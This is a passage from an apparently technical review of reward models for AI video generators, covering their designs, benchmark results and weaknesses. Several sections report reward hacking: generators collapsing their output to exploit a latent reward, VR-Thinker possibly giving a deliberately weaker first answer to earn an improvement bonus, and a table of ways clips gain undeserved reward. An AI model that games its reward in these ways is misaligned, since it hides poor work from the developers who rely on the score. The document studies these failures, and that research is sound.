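| 0 to 0.2 | 83.4% | 77.0% | 70% | 77% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 84.9% | 78.5% | 72% | 86% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 84.7% | 79.8% | 73% | 89% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 84.4% | 82.0% | 76% | 89% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 83.4% | 83.0% | 81% | 87% |
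| Average | 84.2% | 80.1% | 74.4% | 85.6% |

On unfamiliar generators, accuracy rises from 70% on the cleanest latents to 81% on the noisiest. The main model's accuracy is almost flat on Wan2.1's clips, though Mi and colleagues call the rise an inversion of the pattern there. In the loss experiment, accuracy rises by 6 points with noise even though the generator stays the same, so part of the 11-point rise may not come from the change of generator.

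The PAVRM paper attributes the result to texture in clean latents that is specific to each generator. On this account, a PAVRM trained on Wan2.1 learns to rely on that generator's texture, which misleads it on clips from other generators, while heavy noise hides the texture and leaves the large-scale errors. If this were the main cause, the PAVRM trained on Wan2.1 should fall furthest behind the one trained on the other generators when the latents are cleanest. The gap is 7 points on the cleanest latents, 16 in the middle and 6 at the noisiest level. The narrowing at high noise fits the explanation, but the small gap on the cleanest latents does not.

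Another explanation is that the test set covers only deformed human bodies, such as those with distorted limbs, and gross deformities are the faults most likely to remain visible under noise. A test of subtler faults, such as an object that speeds up unnaturally, might show no advantage for noisy latents. The first frame and prompt could also matter, since a scene that is difficult for Wan2.1 is probably difficult for other generators. Blurring the clean clips and checking whether accuracy on the other generators improves would test the texture explanation more directly.

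All ten accuracies on other generators are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 clips. Each figure would then have a standard error of around 4 points. This is enough evidence that PAVRM retains some accuracy on new generators, but the pattern across noise levels is less certain.

### Training the generator through PAVRM

PRFL (Process Reward Feedback Learning) uses PAVRM to train a generator. GRPO and DPO compare several clips, but PRFL calculates directly how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the score. It works as follows:

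1. Choose a random noise level s.
2. Let the generator denoise from pure noise until it is one step away from s, without storing the intermediate results needed to trace the score back to the weights.
3. Take the last step and store those results.
4. Score the latent at s with PAVRM, and adjust the generator's weights to raise the score.

The loss is −λr(x_s, s, p), where r is PAVRM's score, p is the prompt and λ sets the strength of the update. Mi and colleagues alternate these updates with ordinary training on real videos to stop the generator from drifting too far.

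PRFL never decodes the latent, which saves a lot of memory. Training through a pixel-based reward on all 81 frames of a clip ran out of memory, while PRFL needed 67 GB. It was also about 1.4 times as fast as a pixel-based method that decoded only the first frame.

On the researchers' own prompts, the share of clips with substantial motion rose from 22% to 68%, and a measure of correct human anatomy rose from 84.2 to 94.7. Training on real videos alone raised these figures to 44% and 92.8, so most of the anatomy gain did not require PAVRM. In 2,250 comparisons, human judges preferred PRFL to three other training methods, though the clips came from only 25 prompts.

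PAVRM's score was least useful for training at high noise levels. When PRFL used only the noisiest third of the steps, the average across all quality measures rose from 81.0 to 82.3. It reached 87.0 with the middle third, 85.0 with the least noisy third and 89.6 with all the steps. Since PAVRM classifies very noisy latents about as well as clean ones, its accuracy at a given noise level seems a poor guide to how much a generator will learn from training at that level.

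A generator can also learn to exploit a latent reward. In the experiment described earlier, where generated videos lost most of their motion, Su and colleagues used a reward model with much the same design as PAVRM. That generator was also training on real videos. Without them, its clips began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100. Su and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a decoder, which lets the generator directly adjust the numbers that the reward model scores. After 500 updates, the reward model gave generated latents an average score of 0.75 and real ones 0.55.

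PRFL increased motion, so the collapse isn't inevitable. Su and colleagues used a generator with 1.3 billion parameters and Mi and colleagues used one with 14 billion. Their labels and losses also differed, so it's hard to say what prevented the collapse. Su and colleagues restored the motion by continually retraining the scoring layers on the generator's latest output, but a measure of image quality stayed below its starting value, at 64.4 against 67.9.

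### WMReward: scoring by surprise

V-JEPA 2 learned from videos with parts hidden. Its encoder turns video into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the video's content), and its predictor estimates the embeddings of the hidden parts. Predicting embeddings is easier than predicting pixels because the model can ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

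Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, use this ability to score generated clips. They slide a 16-frame window along the clip, moving it eight frames at a time. V-JEPA 2 encodes the first eight frames and predicts the embedding of the next eight, ẑ_k. It then encodes the whole window, which gives the embedding of the eight frames that the generator actually produced, z_k. The surprise score is

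S(x) = (1/K) Σ_k [1 − cos(ẑ_k, z_k)]

where K is the number of windows and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lower surprise is better, so the reward is −S(x).

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and V-JEPA 2 predicted (3, 4). If the frames' embedding is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the surprise is 0.04. If a ball vanishes and the embedding is (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.60 and the surprise is 0.40. In a clip with three windows, one such error raises the average surprise from 0.04 to 0.16. In a five-second clip at 24 frames per second, which has 14 windows, the same error raises it only to 0.066. A brief violation in a long clip could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between clips.

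WMReward steers sampling in two ways. Best-of-N selection keeps the clip with the lowest surprise out of N. In guidance, WMReward intervenes while the generator is still denoising. It estimates the finished clip from the current latent, calculates how the surprise would change with that latent, and shifts the next step towards lower surprise:

new direction = generator's direction − λ × gradient of S(estimated clip)

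A developer can combine the two by selecting among guided clips. WMReward can also be one of several tools, as in the agent covered in the Reward as an Agent section.

### Physics benchmarks and human judgments

PhysicsIQ is a benchmark of filmed physical events. The generator receives one frame or three seconds of video and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the result matches the real footage in its pixels and in where and when motion occurs. Yuan and colleagues also tried selecting clips by asking Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM, whether the physics looked right.

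| Generator and input | Ordinary sampling | Guidance only | Best of 16 | Guidance and best of 16 | Best of 16 by Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM, image | 27.8 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| MAGI-1, image | 29.8 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 36.3 | 30.2 |
| MAGI-1, video | 55.2 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Wan2.2, image | 38.3 | – | 44.4 | – | 38.5 |
| Sora 2, image | 42.3 | – | 46.4 | – | 42.5 |

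WMReward improved all five results by at least 4 points, while selection by Qwen3-VL barely helped, though newer VLMs may do better. Nearly all of WMReward's improvement comes from selection. Guidance alone had almost no effect and made generation about five times slower. Best-of-16 selection also takes a lot of compute, because the generator has to make sixteen clips.

PhysicsIQ suits a prediction-based score because it rewards clips for matching real footage, even though a physically possible clip can differ from that footage.

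VideoPhy uses text prompts and has no footage to match. An automatic judge passed 25.0% of MAGI-1's ordinary clips on physics and 33.1% of those made with guidance and selection, but the share that followed the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. Surprise doesn't depend on the prompt, so WMReward can give a higher score to a clip that leaves out the requested action. Leaving out a complicated action may well make the clip easier to predict.

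Human judges compared the same kinds of clips and, leaving out ties, preferred the physics of the WMReward version in 54.9% of comparisons for MAGI-1 and 53.1% for vLDM on PhysicsIQ. On VideoPhy, the figures were 59.3% and 56.2%. For how well the clips followed the prompt, the judges preferred the WMReward version on PhysicsIQ in 55.7% of comparisons for MAGI-1 and 51.3% for vLDM, but found almost no difference on VideoPhy. Yuan and colleagues' headline improvement of 11.4% is the gap between 55.7% and 44.3% in overall preference for MAGI-1 on VideoPhy, the largest of the four overall gaps.

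Some of the reported rates count a tie as half a win. One of these is 58.7%, while the corresponding rate without ties is 54.9%. Counting ties this way can only move a rate towards 50%, so the two figures can't come from the same set of votes. People still seem to prefer the selected clips, but by a modest margin.

### Predictable and possible events

PAVRM probably recognises only the kinds of fault its labels cover. It learned from clips of people, and its tests on other generators covered only human deformities, so its accuracy on other subjects, such as breaking crockery, is unknown. WMReward doesn't depend on annotators, but it measures how well V-JEPA 2 can predict a clip, so it could give a low score to a real event that is abrupt or unusual and a high score to a clip in which nothing happens.

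Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that surprise reflects other visual factors as well as physics. WMReward often failed to improve clips of abrupt events, such as a lit match bursting a balloon. The generator may never have produced a good candidate, so these failures don't show that the score penalises real events.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this more directly in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. For each case they made one continuation in which the ball stops at platform height and another in which it keeps falling. Stopping is correct when the platform is there and impossible when there is an opening.

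In both cases, V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, probably because continued falling is easier to predict than a sudden stop. As a result, balls that passed through the platform scored better on average than balls that landed on it. A fixed cutoff on the error flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip of a ball landing on the platform.

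Choosing the clip with the lowest error doesn't require a fixed cutoff, but it would also fail here. The two continuations share the same opening frames, like two candidates for one prompt, and the ball that falls through the platform would usually be chosen because its error is lower. Hristov and colleagues used simulated scenes, measured error with absolute differences instead of cosines, and predicted 36 frames from 12, so the effect may be larger or smaller for WMReward. WMReward's gains on PhysicsIQ probably come from rejecting clips with more common faults, such as objects that flicker, change shape or disappear.

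V-JEPA 2's features contain some physical information. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them that distinguished possible from impossible events with 58% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A reward model trained on labels could use that information even when prediction error does not reflect it.

The evidence on whether WMReward favours static clips is mixed. Hristov and colleagues took 192 videos of physical interactions and replaced each 16-frame window with a single repeated frame. The still versions usually had higher error than the originals. This result may not carry over to WMReward, which encodes only the context, because their encoder also processed the frames to be predicted. On PhysicsIQ, best-of-16 selection raised MAGI-1's overlap with the place and timing of real motion from 0.146 to 0.239 for image inputs, which it could not have done by choosing static clips.

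Static clips may be a bigger problem in training. In *PhysForce*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with a similar V-JEPA reward and warn that static clips and visual artefacts can score highly. They added a filter that discards clips with too little or too much motion, unstable frames or poor image quality before the reward can influence training.

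## VR-Thinker and FIRM-Video: inspecting a clip in several steps

Averaging can dilute a brief error, as it does in WMReward's surprise score, and a reward model that samples only a few frames can miss the error altogether. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 16% of the clips in VideoGen-RewardBench have roughly 49 frames and another 16% have roughly 173. Suppose a reward model takes four evenly spaced frames from a clip in which a hand has a sixth finger for ten frames. In the shorter clip, the sampled frames are about 12 frames apart, so the chance that one of them shows the error is about 82%. In the longer clip, they are about 43 frames apart, and the chance falls to 23%.

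Sampling more frames seems to do little for existing reward models. Going from 8 frames to 256 changed the accuracy of two of them by at most 1.2 percentage points on any of three benchmarks, and the longer input no longer fitted on one GPU. The alternative is to change how the clip is inspected. VR-Thinker requests extra frames while judging, FIRM-Video's developers check clips against a list of questions, and WorldReward judges a long clip in pieces.

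### Requesting frames and forgetting them

VR-Thinker compares two clips made from the same prompt. It receives four frames from each clip and the total number of frames, which indicates how much the sample leaves out. The model writes a short summary of the frames, then its reasoning, then an answer. The answer names a winner, or a tie, for text alignment, visual quality, motion quality and the comparison overall. If the answer is provisional, the model adds a confidence level and can request more frames by number, which a program then supplies.

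Frames take up far more of the input than text does. One frame costs about 500 tokens (the units in which a VLM processes its input), while the text of one step usually costs fewer than 400. VR-Thinker therefore keeps the frames from each request for a fixed number of rounds, p, and then drops them. The visual input stays at about

(N_in + p × N_ex) × V

tokens, where N_in is the number of starting frames, N_ex the number of frames per request and V the cost of one frame. With eight starting frames, eight frames per request and p = 1, that is 8,000 tokens, whether the model makes one request or five. Keeping every frame through five requests would take 24,000. The cost of forgetting is that dropped frames survive only in the written summaries. If a summary omits a detail, the model has to request the frame again to recover it.

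One example in the paper uses the prompt "a girl is walking forward, camera moves down". The judgment goes as follows:

1. The model reads four frames from each clip. Clip 1 shows the girl, and clip 2 shows an empty street.
2. It writes that she may appear in clip 2 between the sampled frames. Its provisional answer favours clip 1 on text alignment, visual quality and overall, with a tie on motion, at the lowest confidence level.
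3. It requests four more frames from each clip.
4. The street in clip 2 is still empty, and the girl's walk in clip 1 looks smooth. The final answer favours clip 1 on everything.

Wang and colleagues call this overly cautious reasoning and count it as a failure, because the winner was already clear. The request seems defensible, though, since four frames can't establish that nobody walks down a street. The researchers say such extra requests rarely change the result and occur mainly when a pair is ambiguous or unlike the training data. If so, distribution shift will slow VR-Thinker down even where it doesn't reduce accuracy.

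### Three stages of training

VR-Thinker starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM. In the first stage, the researchers had GPT-4o write judgments in the format described above, kept about 1,200 whose verdicts all matched the human labels, and trained the model to imitate them. This mainly teaches the format, since replacing GPT-4o with either of two open models barely changed the final accuracy.

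In the second stage, the model writes several judgments for each of many more pairs, and trains on the ones in which every verdict is correct. The third stage uses GRPO. The reward model is now the policy, and human labels provide most of its reward:

accuracy = 0.5 × (1 if the overall verdict is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (share of the three qualities judged correctly)

Rewarding only the overall verdict would reinforce many lucky guesses, because that verdict has only three possible values. Wang and colleagues estimate that if 70% of answers are correct, 15% of all answers are correct by luck. With four verdicts there are 81 possible combinations, and they estimate 0.4%. That is probably too low, because it treats all 81 combinations as equally likely guesses, whereas the clip that wins overall usually wins on most of the qualities too.

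The model also receives small rewards for correct formatting and for requesting frames when few of its other attempts at the same pair did so. It receives a further bonus of 0.2 times the improvement in accuracy from its first provisional answer to its final one. If every part of the final answer about the girl was correct, the provisional answer had an accuracy of 0.83, and the model received a bonus of 0.03 for the second look.

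The reward model can hack this bonus during its own training by making its first answer worse without improving its last one. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why a larger bonus did not help, since the model may have learned to give a neutral first answer.

### Accuracy outside the training data

UnifiedReward-Think also reasons in text before it answers, but it receives all its frames at the start. The table gives accuracy on pairs without ties and the time and memory needed for one comparison on a single GPU. MJ-Bench-Video is another set of human judgments of generated clips.

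| | UnifiedReward-Think, 8 frames | UnifiedReward-Think, 32 frames | VR-Thinker | VR-Thinker without MJ-Bench training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 80.4% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 79.1% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 71.9% | 72.5% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Seconds per comparison | 5.4 | 10.3 | 7.6 | – |
| Memory for the processed input | 4.1 GB | 16.1 GB | 7.1 GB | – |

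The last column comes from a test of generalisation. The paper's table seems to swap the headings of GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench, so the rows here follow its main results. Wang and colleagues count GenAI-Bench as outside the training data because they trained on none of its pairs, and VideoGen-RewardBench because its clips come from a separate public collection with different generators and settings. But MJ-Bench-Video's training and test sets come from a random split of one dataset, so they retrained the model without that dataset.

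Accuracy on MJ-Bench-Video fell by only half a point, and the model stayed ahead of UnifiedReward-Think. This is encouraging, but MJ-Bench supplied only about 4% of the training pairs. Nearly all the rest came from the 182,000 pairs that trained VideoReward, so VideoGen-RewardBench is unfamiliar only to the extent that it differs from those pairs. The same team annotated both sets, and at least one generator, Kling 1.5, supplied clips to both. GenAI-Bench is the cleaner test, and the model leads UnifiedReward-Think with 32 frames by 1.3 points there.

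The results on long clips are better evidence for requesting frames. VR-Thinker's accuracy was less than 1 point lower on the longest 10% of clips in each benchmark than on the full benchmark, while UnifiedReward-Think's accuracy with 8 frames was 2.3 to 4 points lower. We would expect this difference if a fixed sample of frames misses more in longer clips.

### What the extra steps cost

VR-Thinker takes 40% longer and uses 74% more memory than UnifiedReward-Think on 8 frames, but it needs less time and memory than UnifiedReward-Think on 32 frames. Writing out any reasoning at all adds more time than switching from UnifiedReward-Think on 8 frames to VR-Thinker. Plain UnifiedReward, which answers without extended reasoning, takes 0.9 seconds on 8 frames, about an eighth of VR-Thinker's time.

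Training a generator multiplies this computing time. A GRPO group of eight clips contains 28 pairs, and comparing them one after another would take VR-Thinker about three and a half minutes and plain UnifiedReward 26 seconds. A reward model that scores clips separately needs only eight evaluations. Developers can run comparisons in parallel or compare fewer pairs, but requesting frames often is more practical for filtering a dataset once than for scoring clips at every training step.

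### A checklist before the score

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-Video*, avoid most of this cost by inspecting clips in several steps only when they make training data. For instruction following, meaning how well a clip matches its prompt, their procedure has three parts. A language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance m from 1 to 5. A proprietary VLM answers the questions from the frames. The score is then the importance-weighted share of questions answered yes:

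s = Σ m_i z_i / Σ m_i, where z_i is 1 for yes and 0 for no

The final step maps s to a rating:

| Share satisfied | Rating |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.35 to below 0.70 | 2 |
| 0.70 to below 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.85 to below 1 | 4 |
| Exactly 1 | 5 |

One prompt in the paper asks for hot milk with turmeric, including bright turmeric powder, a golden colour and steam. Suppose the checklist gives pouring the milk an importance of 5, the powder 4, the colour 3 and the steam 3. A clip that shows the pouring and the colour but no powder or steam scores 8/15 = 0.53, which gives it a rating of 2. If it also showed the powder, it would score 12/15 = 0.80, for a rating of 3. The trained FIRM-Video model gave a 2 to a clip that lacked both the powder and the steam.

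The rating also depends on how finely the language model splits the prompt. If a clip misses one of three equally important requirements, it scores 0.67 and gets a rating of 2, but if it misses one of ten, it scores 0.90 and gets a 4. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because all clips from one prompt share a checklist, but it does affect comparisons between prompts, such as when a developer filters a dataset at a fixed rating. The procedure also counts anything the VLM can't verify as unsatisfied, so a clip whose frames hide a requested object is penalised as much as one that omits it.

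The checklist for world coherence (whether things look and move plausibly) is based on the clip. A VLM lists the objects and actions it finds without seeing the prompt, so that small or unrequested objects are checked too. Each object or action then gets its own questions about faults. If a person in the clip has a fault on one of four questions, that person's share of questions passed is 0.75. Unusual events that the prompt requested, such as a flying horse, don't count as faults. Perceptual quality, which covers blur, flicker and similar defects, has one standard checklist, and the VLM rates it directly.

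The researchers ran this procedure on 29,348 clips from more than 20 generators, turned the answers into short written explanations, and trained two 8-billion-parameter VLMs on the explanations and ratings. Although its training labels came from a multi-step procedure, the finished reward model, FIRM-Video-8B, reads eight frames in a single pass and writes no checklist.

Experts rated 250 other clips from 1 to 5. In the table, error is the average difference between the model's rating and the experts' rating. Rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the clips in the experts' order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

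| Model | Instruction following: error, rank correlation | World coherence: error, rank correlation | Perceptual quality: error, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.93, 0.60 | 1.79, 0.29 | 1.28, 0.34 |
| FIRM-Video-8B from Qwen3-VL | 0.65, 0.69 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.82, 0.51 |
| Full checklist procedure | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.74, 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62, 0.74 | 1.66, 0.49 | 0.95, 0.51 |
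| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77, 0.71 | 1.27, 0.54 | 1.44, 0.41 |

The small model keeps most of the procedure's accuracy, with an overall error of 0.78 compared with the procedure's 0.73. It loses more in ranking, at least for coherence and quality. Its apparent lead over the large general models comes mostly from using the five-point scale as the experts do. On world coherence, its error is well below Gemini's, but the two rank the clips about equally well, and selection depends on ranking.

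The 250 clips come partly from VideoFeedback2, which also supplied about nine-tenths of the training clips, so MJ-Bench-Video is a better test of distribution shift. Training still raised overall preference accuracy there, from 21.2% to 27.8% for the Qwen-based model and from 27.2% to 31.1% for the InternVL3-based one, but the lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro disappeared, since Gemini reached 33.1%. These figures include ties, for which a correct answer earns only half credit, so they aren't comparable with VR-Thinker's.

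Using FIRM-Video-8B to choose among eight clips raised the VBench total by 1.1 to 2.0 points over random choice for three generators, more than using VideoScore2 or either untrained VLM did. But VBench's measure of how many clips contain substantial movement fell for two of the generators, from 73.6 to 65.3 in the worse case. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a generator with the model.

### Judging a long clip in chunks

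Some world models let a user steer a virtual camera with commands such as "forward" or "look up", and generate what the camera would see. Whether a clip follows the commands is separate from how good it looks. Each command takes effect within a few frames, so a judge that processes the whole clip and all the commands together can easily match frames to the wrong command.

*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the list of commands into chunks of four. For each chunk, its reward model compares two clips using six images: the starting picture, a grid with the start, middle and end of every action, and four panels that each contrast the first and last frame of one action. If the command was "forward", objects should grow larger between those frames. The model judges separately which clip follows the commands better and which has better visual quality, with ties allowed. The clip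 that wins more chunks wins the comparison.

Voting can correct isolated mistakes. If each of five verdicts were correct 70% of the time, with independent errors, the majority would be correct 84% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because one model judges all the chunks and may make the same mistake in each. Voting also ignores the size of a win. A clip that is slightly better in three chunks but turns to noise in the fourth still wins 3–1. The starting picture helps the model notice when the original scene drifts, but an object that first appears in the second chunk could change shape by the fourth without affecting either chunk's verdict.

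WorldReward agreed with human labels on 760 pairs more often than GPT-5.5 did, by 3.4 percentage points on following the commands, 1.5 on appearance and 3.6 on motion. Those margins correspond to about 26, 11 and 27 pairs, so the appearance margin could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote WorldReward's training labels, a GPT-5.5 agent checked them with tools, and people reviewed some of the corrections. The checking accounted for most of the improvement over training on Gemini's labels directly.

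These margins combine results across several world models, so they don't show how accuracy changes on an unfamiliar generator. Wang and colleagues also trained the world model HY-WorldPlay 1.5 against WorldReward, and human judges confirmed that it improved in command-following and visual quality. This is a harder test than agreement on fixed pairs, but WorldReward's training data already included clips from HY-WorldPlay.

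### A criterion missing from training

The criterion can change as well as the clips. A developer may train a reward model to judge visual quality and later need it to judge how well clips match their prompts. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of change with a reward model that writes a rubric before it sees the clip. The rubric lists several themes with weights and advice on what to check. The model writes the rubric using only the prompt and the name of the criterion, so it can't relax the standard to suit a weak clip.

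The model then scores each theme from 1 to 5 by calculating the expected value of its rating. If it assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the score is 4.1. Another clip with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 4.3, whereas a model that printed its most likely rating would give both clips a 4. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote its scores as text, it gave different scores to the two clips in only 58 of 240 pairs. With expected values, it did so in 239.

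RewardVerse was trained on 480 pairs, 30 for each of 16 criteria. The criteria included visual quality ("seen" in the table) but not text alignment ("unseen"), and these labels apply only to RewardVerse. The table gives its accuracy on both criteria in VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Visual quality (seen) | Text alignment (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardVerse | 66.0% | 62.3% |
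| VisionReward | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| VideoScore2 | 63.0% | 49.7% |
| VideoReward | 75.6% | 72.2% |

Tang and colleagues report a 7-point lead on visual quality over VisionReward, which they call the strongest comparable model. On pairs without ties, however, VideoScore2 is stronger than VisionReward, and the lead over it is 3 points. On text alignment, the lead over the next-best comparable model is only 1.2 points. They treat VideoReward as an upper limit, not a competitor, because they regard its training data as the source that defines the benchmark. VR-Thinker was trained on the same data, but its developers call the benchmark out-of-distribution, which is incompatible with Tang and colleagues' description.

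RewardVerse generalizes somewhat to the new criterion, but it's unclear how much of this comes from its training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had already learned a lot about matching pictures to text. Its accuracy on text alignment before training would show how much the 480 pairs added, but the comparison doesn't include that figure.

Tang and colleagues also trained the generator Wan2.2 for visual quality, once with RewardVerse as the reward model and once with VideoReward. Image quality rose slightly from 0.640, to 0.653 with RewardVerse and 0.648 with VideoReward. VBench's text score rose from 0.428 to 0.446 with RewardVerse but fell to 0.392 with VideoReward. The drop resembles the result of the earlier run, in which a generator raised VideoReward's other scores by following prompts less closely.

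### Same backbone, same data, same budget

A reward model that takes several steps usually also differs from its competitors in backbone, training data and computing budget. The fairest comparison in these papers is in RewardVerse, where Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 480 pairs as the full method, but without a rubric. The resulting model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for the full method and 0.23 before any training.

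The rubric therefore seems to help when data is scarce, but only after the model has learned to write and use it. Adding a fixed rubric to the untrained model lowered pairwise accuracy from 79.5% to 75.4%. With fixed rubrics and a trained scorer, the rank correlation was 0.36, barely higher than without rubrics. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the initial rubrics and the full method takes more computation. The comparison also uses the same benchmark that supplied the training criteria, so it doesn't show whether the advantage holds under distribution shift. RewardVerse examines the clip only once, after it has written the rubric.

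The closest test of whether VR-Thinker benefits from inspecting a clip again replaced the frames it requested with random frames from the same clip. Accuracy clearly fell, so the choice of frames matters, but the model was trained to receive the frames it requested, and the substitution itself may have lowered accuracy. A more informative baseline would train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same pairs, with text reasoning and 16 frames from the start. The VR-Thinker paper has no such baseline, so the model's lead of 1 to 3 points over UnifiedReward-Think could come from the training data or the reward design as easily as from inspecting the clip again.

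FIRM-Video's ablation kept the questions and answers fixed and changed the weights. Weighting by importance reduced the error on world coherence from 0.86 to 0.80 and left the error on instruction following at 0.68. To measure what the checklist contributes, Zhang and colleagues would need to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on ratings that the same proprietary VLM gave without a checklist. If that model did nearly as well, most of the improvement would come from copying a stronger model.

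## Reward as an Agent: checking generated robot video in stages

A realistic clip can still show a robot failing at its task, so a reward model for robot video has to check task success as well as realism. HERO and WorldPhyReward check both in one pass. Reward as an Agent checks a clip in stages, using tools, and then applies fixed rules that can cancel the score.

### HERO's four scores

*ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HERO, a reward model used to train the video generator Cosmos on robot tasks. HERO scores each clip separately for physical realism, plausible robot motion, task completion and visual quality. Each score comes from its own small network, attached at a different depth of InternVideo2, a video-understanding network. The physics score uses layer 8 because early layers capture edges and fine motion. The robot-motion score uses layer 16, task completion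 uses layer 32, and visual quality uses the final output. When all four scores used the final layer, accuracy fell by 12.5 points.

The labels came from GPT-4o, which graded about 20,000 recordings from RH20T, a robot manipulation dataset, from 1 to 6 on each of the four qualities. The researchers then paired recordings that had the same instruction and whose grades differed by at least 2 on one quality and by at most 0.5 on the other three, which meant an exact match because the grades are whole numbers. About 195,000 of the 235,000 training pairs are of this kind. The rest compare recordings that are very different or very similar overall.

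Suppose two recordings have grades of 5 and 2 for physical realism and match on everything else. The first part of the loss applies the Bradley–Terry penalty to the physical realism score alone. It gives the pair a weight of 6, the grade difference of 3 doubled because only one quality differs. The second part applies the same penalty to a weighted sum of all four scores, which keeps them on a common scale. Without the first part, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 65.4%.

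The 85.3% measures HERO's agreement with five expert volunteers on 300 other RH20T recordings. Of the four scores, physics had the lowest agreement, at 79.1%. The recordings show real robots, so they can't contain violations of physics such as a hand passing through a cup. Yet in about 55,000 training pairs, GPT-4o graded one real recording at least two points below another for physical realism. It's hard to say why, but the low grades may reflect dropped objects or awkward camera views. HERO is used to score generated clips, where violations of physics do occur, and the 85.3% doesn't measure how well it does that.

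After training against HERO, Cosmos's total on the researchers' own benchmark rose from 54.4 to 61.9. GPT-4o graded that benchmark too, so its scores probably share some of HERO's errors. The runs that trained on only some of HERO's scores are more informative. Training on physics and robot motion alone gave 49.2, and training on task completion and visual quality alone gave 51.3. Both are below Cosmos's 54.4 before training, so optimising half of the criteria made the clips worse overall.

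### WorldPhyReward on unfamiliar generators

Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, collected human labels on generated clips. Four annotators with experience in robotics answered seven yes-or-no questions about roughly 2,000 clips from the generators Cosmos 3, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0. Six questions concern physics:

- whether objects and robot parts keep their identity and number
- whether they keep plausible shapes
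- whether joints and hinges move as they should
- whether solid things stay out of one another
- whether contact explains how objects move
- whether support and gravity explain it

The seventh is whether the clip follows the instruction. GPT-6 Astra wrote a short reason for each violation, and the annotators checked these reasons.

The researchers trained WorldPhyReward from Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM, on more than 10,000 of these ratings. It takes up to 128 frames and, for each question, writes a reason and a 0 or 1. It tended to miss subtle violations, so they doubled the training penalty on answers about violations, which raised accuracy from 66.8% to 73.7%.

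On the same 1,400 held-out ratings, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 71.1% accuracy and GPT-6 Astra 66.8%. Answering "no violation" every time would give 56%. WorldPhyReward was least accurate on the questions about contact (69.5%) and support (65.8%), and Gemini did slightly better on both. All 13 world models that Chu and colleagues evaluated also got their lowest scores on these questions.

To test distribution shift, the researchers asked people to compare pairs of clips made from the same instruction and first frame. WorldPhyReward agreed with people on 39 of 50 pairs from the three generators in its training data, and on 38 of 50 pairs from other generators, including Kling 3.0 and HunyuanVideo. This is encouraging, but with so few pairs, the true loss of accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 18 points. The instructions and first frames also seem to come from the same 300 tasks that supplied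 the training clips, so only the generator was new.

VideoReward agreed with people on 22 of the first 50 pairs and 17 of the second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VideoReward because annotators could declare no preference, and a reward model got such a pair right only if its two scores were equal. WorldPhyReward's totals are whole numbers from 0 to 7 and often tie, while VideoReward's continuous scores almost never do. Ties can't explain all of the gap, because on clips from the familiar generators, VideoReward's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the human physics totals, compared with 0.59 for WorldPhyReward.

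One weakness of WorldPhyReward's total score as a training signal is that a clip can fail the task and still score highly. In one generated clip, a robot is supposed to lay a cucumber across a yellow plate but puts it on the table beyond the plate. The model correctly marks the instruction as not followed, marks no other faults, and gives the clip 6 out of 7. A clip that does the task with two physical faults would get 5. Chu and colleagues have not yet trained a generator on these scores, but one trained on the total could raise its score by producing clips that fail the task with no other faults.

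### Four patterns of undeserved reward

*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of problem in training robot world models against existing reward models. Some runs used VideoReward, and others used UnifiedReward-Flex, a VLM that adapts its criteria to each clip. The rewards stayed within a narrow range and the clips barely improved. The researchers examined the clips and described four patterns, giving one example of each.

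| Pattern | What happens in the clip | Task in the example | Score it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual occlusion | Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides a defect | Move two cans to opposite sides of a tray | VideoReward, visual quality: 0.79 out of 1 |
| Motion degradation | The robot stays still or makes only trivial movements | Grasp a sofa cushion | UnifiedReward-Flex, match with the prompt: 2.76 out of 5 |
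| Background simplification | The scene loses detail that would be hard to generate | Move a green object to a tray | VideoReward, visual quality: 0.80 out of 1 |
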